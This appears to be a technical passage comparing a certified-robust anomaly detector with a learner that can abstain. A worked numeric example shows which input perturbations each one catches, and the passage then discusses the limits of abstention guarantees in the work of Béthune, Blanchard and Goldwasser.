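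Suppose a harmful input has a reading of 2.926 and the attacker can lower it. One detector uses the reading as its score, with slope 1, and flags scores above 2.326, so it certifies that it will still flag the input if the attacker lowers the reading by less than 0.6. A second detector learns a threshold from labels and can abstain. Its labelled examples so far include harmless readings up to 2.0 and harmful ones from 2.6 upwards.

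| Change | New reading | Certified detector | Detector that can abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.426 | flags it, as certified | abstains |
| 0.7 | 2.226 | misses it | abstains |
| 2.0 | 0.926 | misses it | labels it harmless |

For the change of 0.7, the certificate no longer applies, but the second detector passes the input to a person. The change of 2.0 defeats both detectors if the input is still harmful. The abstention theorem does not apply in that case, because no threshold can label a reading of 0.926 harmful and one of 2.0 harmless. The theorem's protection against changes of any size holds only if a rule in the class still labels the altered input correctly. An attacker who can make a harmful input identical to a harmless one violates that condition.

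The certified detector needs no labels, and Béthune and colleagues train theirs only on normal data. The second detector needs both kinds of label and, in the basic model, the correct label after every decision. Blanchard and colleagues show that withholding labels when the learner abstains helps an oblivious attacker only a little, but the learner must still find out whether its predictions were right.

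Abstention guarantees are meaningless when there is nothing to predict. If every observation is labeled "normal", a learner that always predicts "normal" makes no mistakes and never abstains, so it satisfies both bounds while missing every anomaly. Goldwasser and colleagues also give a guarantee for an unsupervised setting, in which the learner chooses what to reject without seeing labels. But that guarantee concerns the errors of a classifier later applied to the accepted observations, so it also requires a prediction task.
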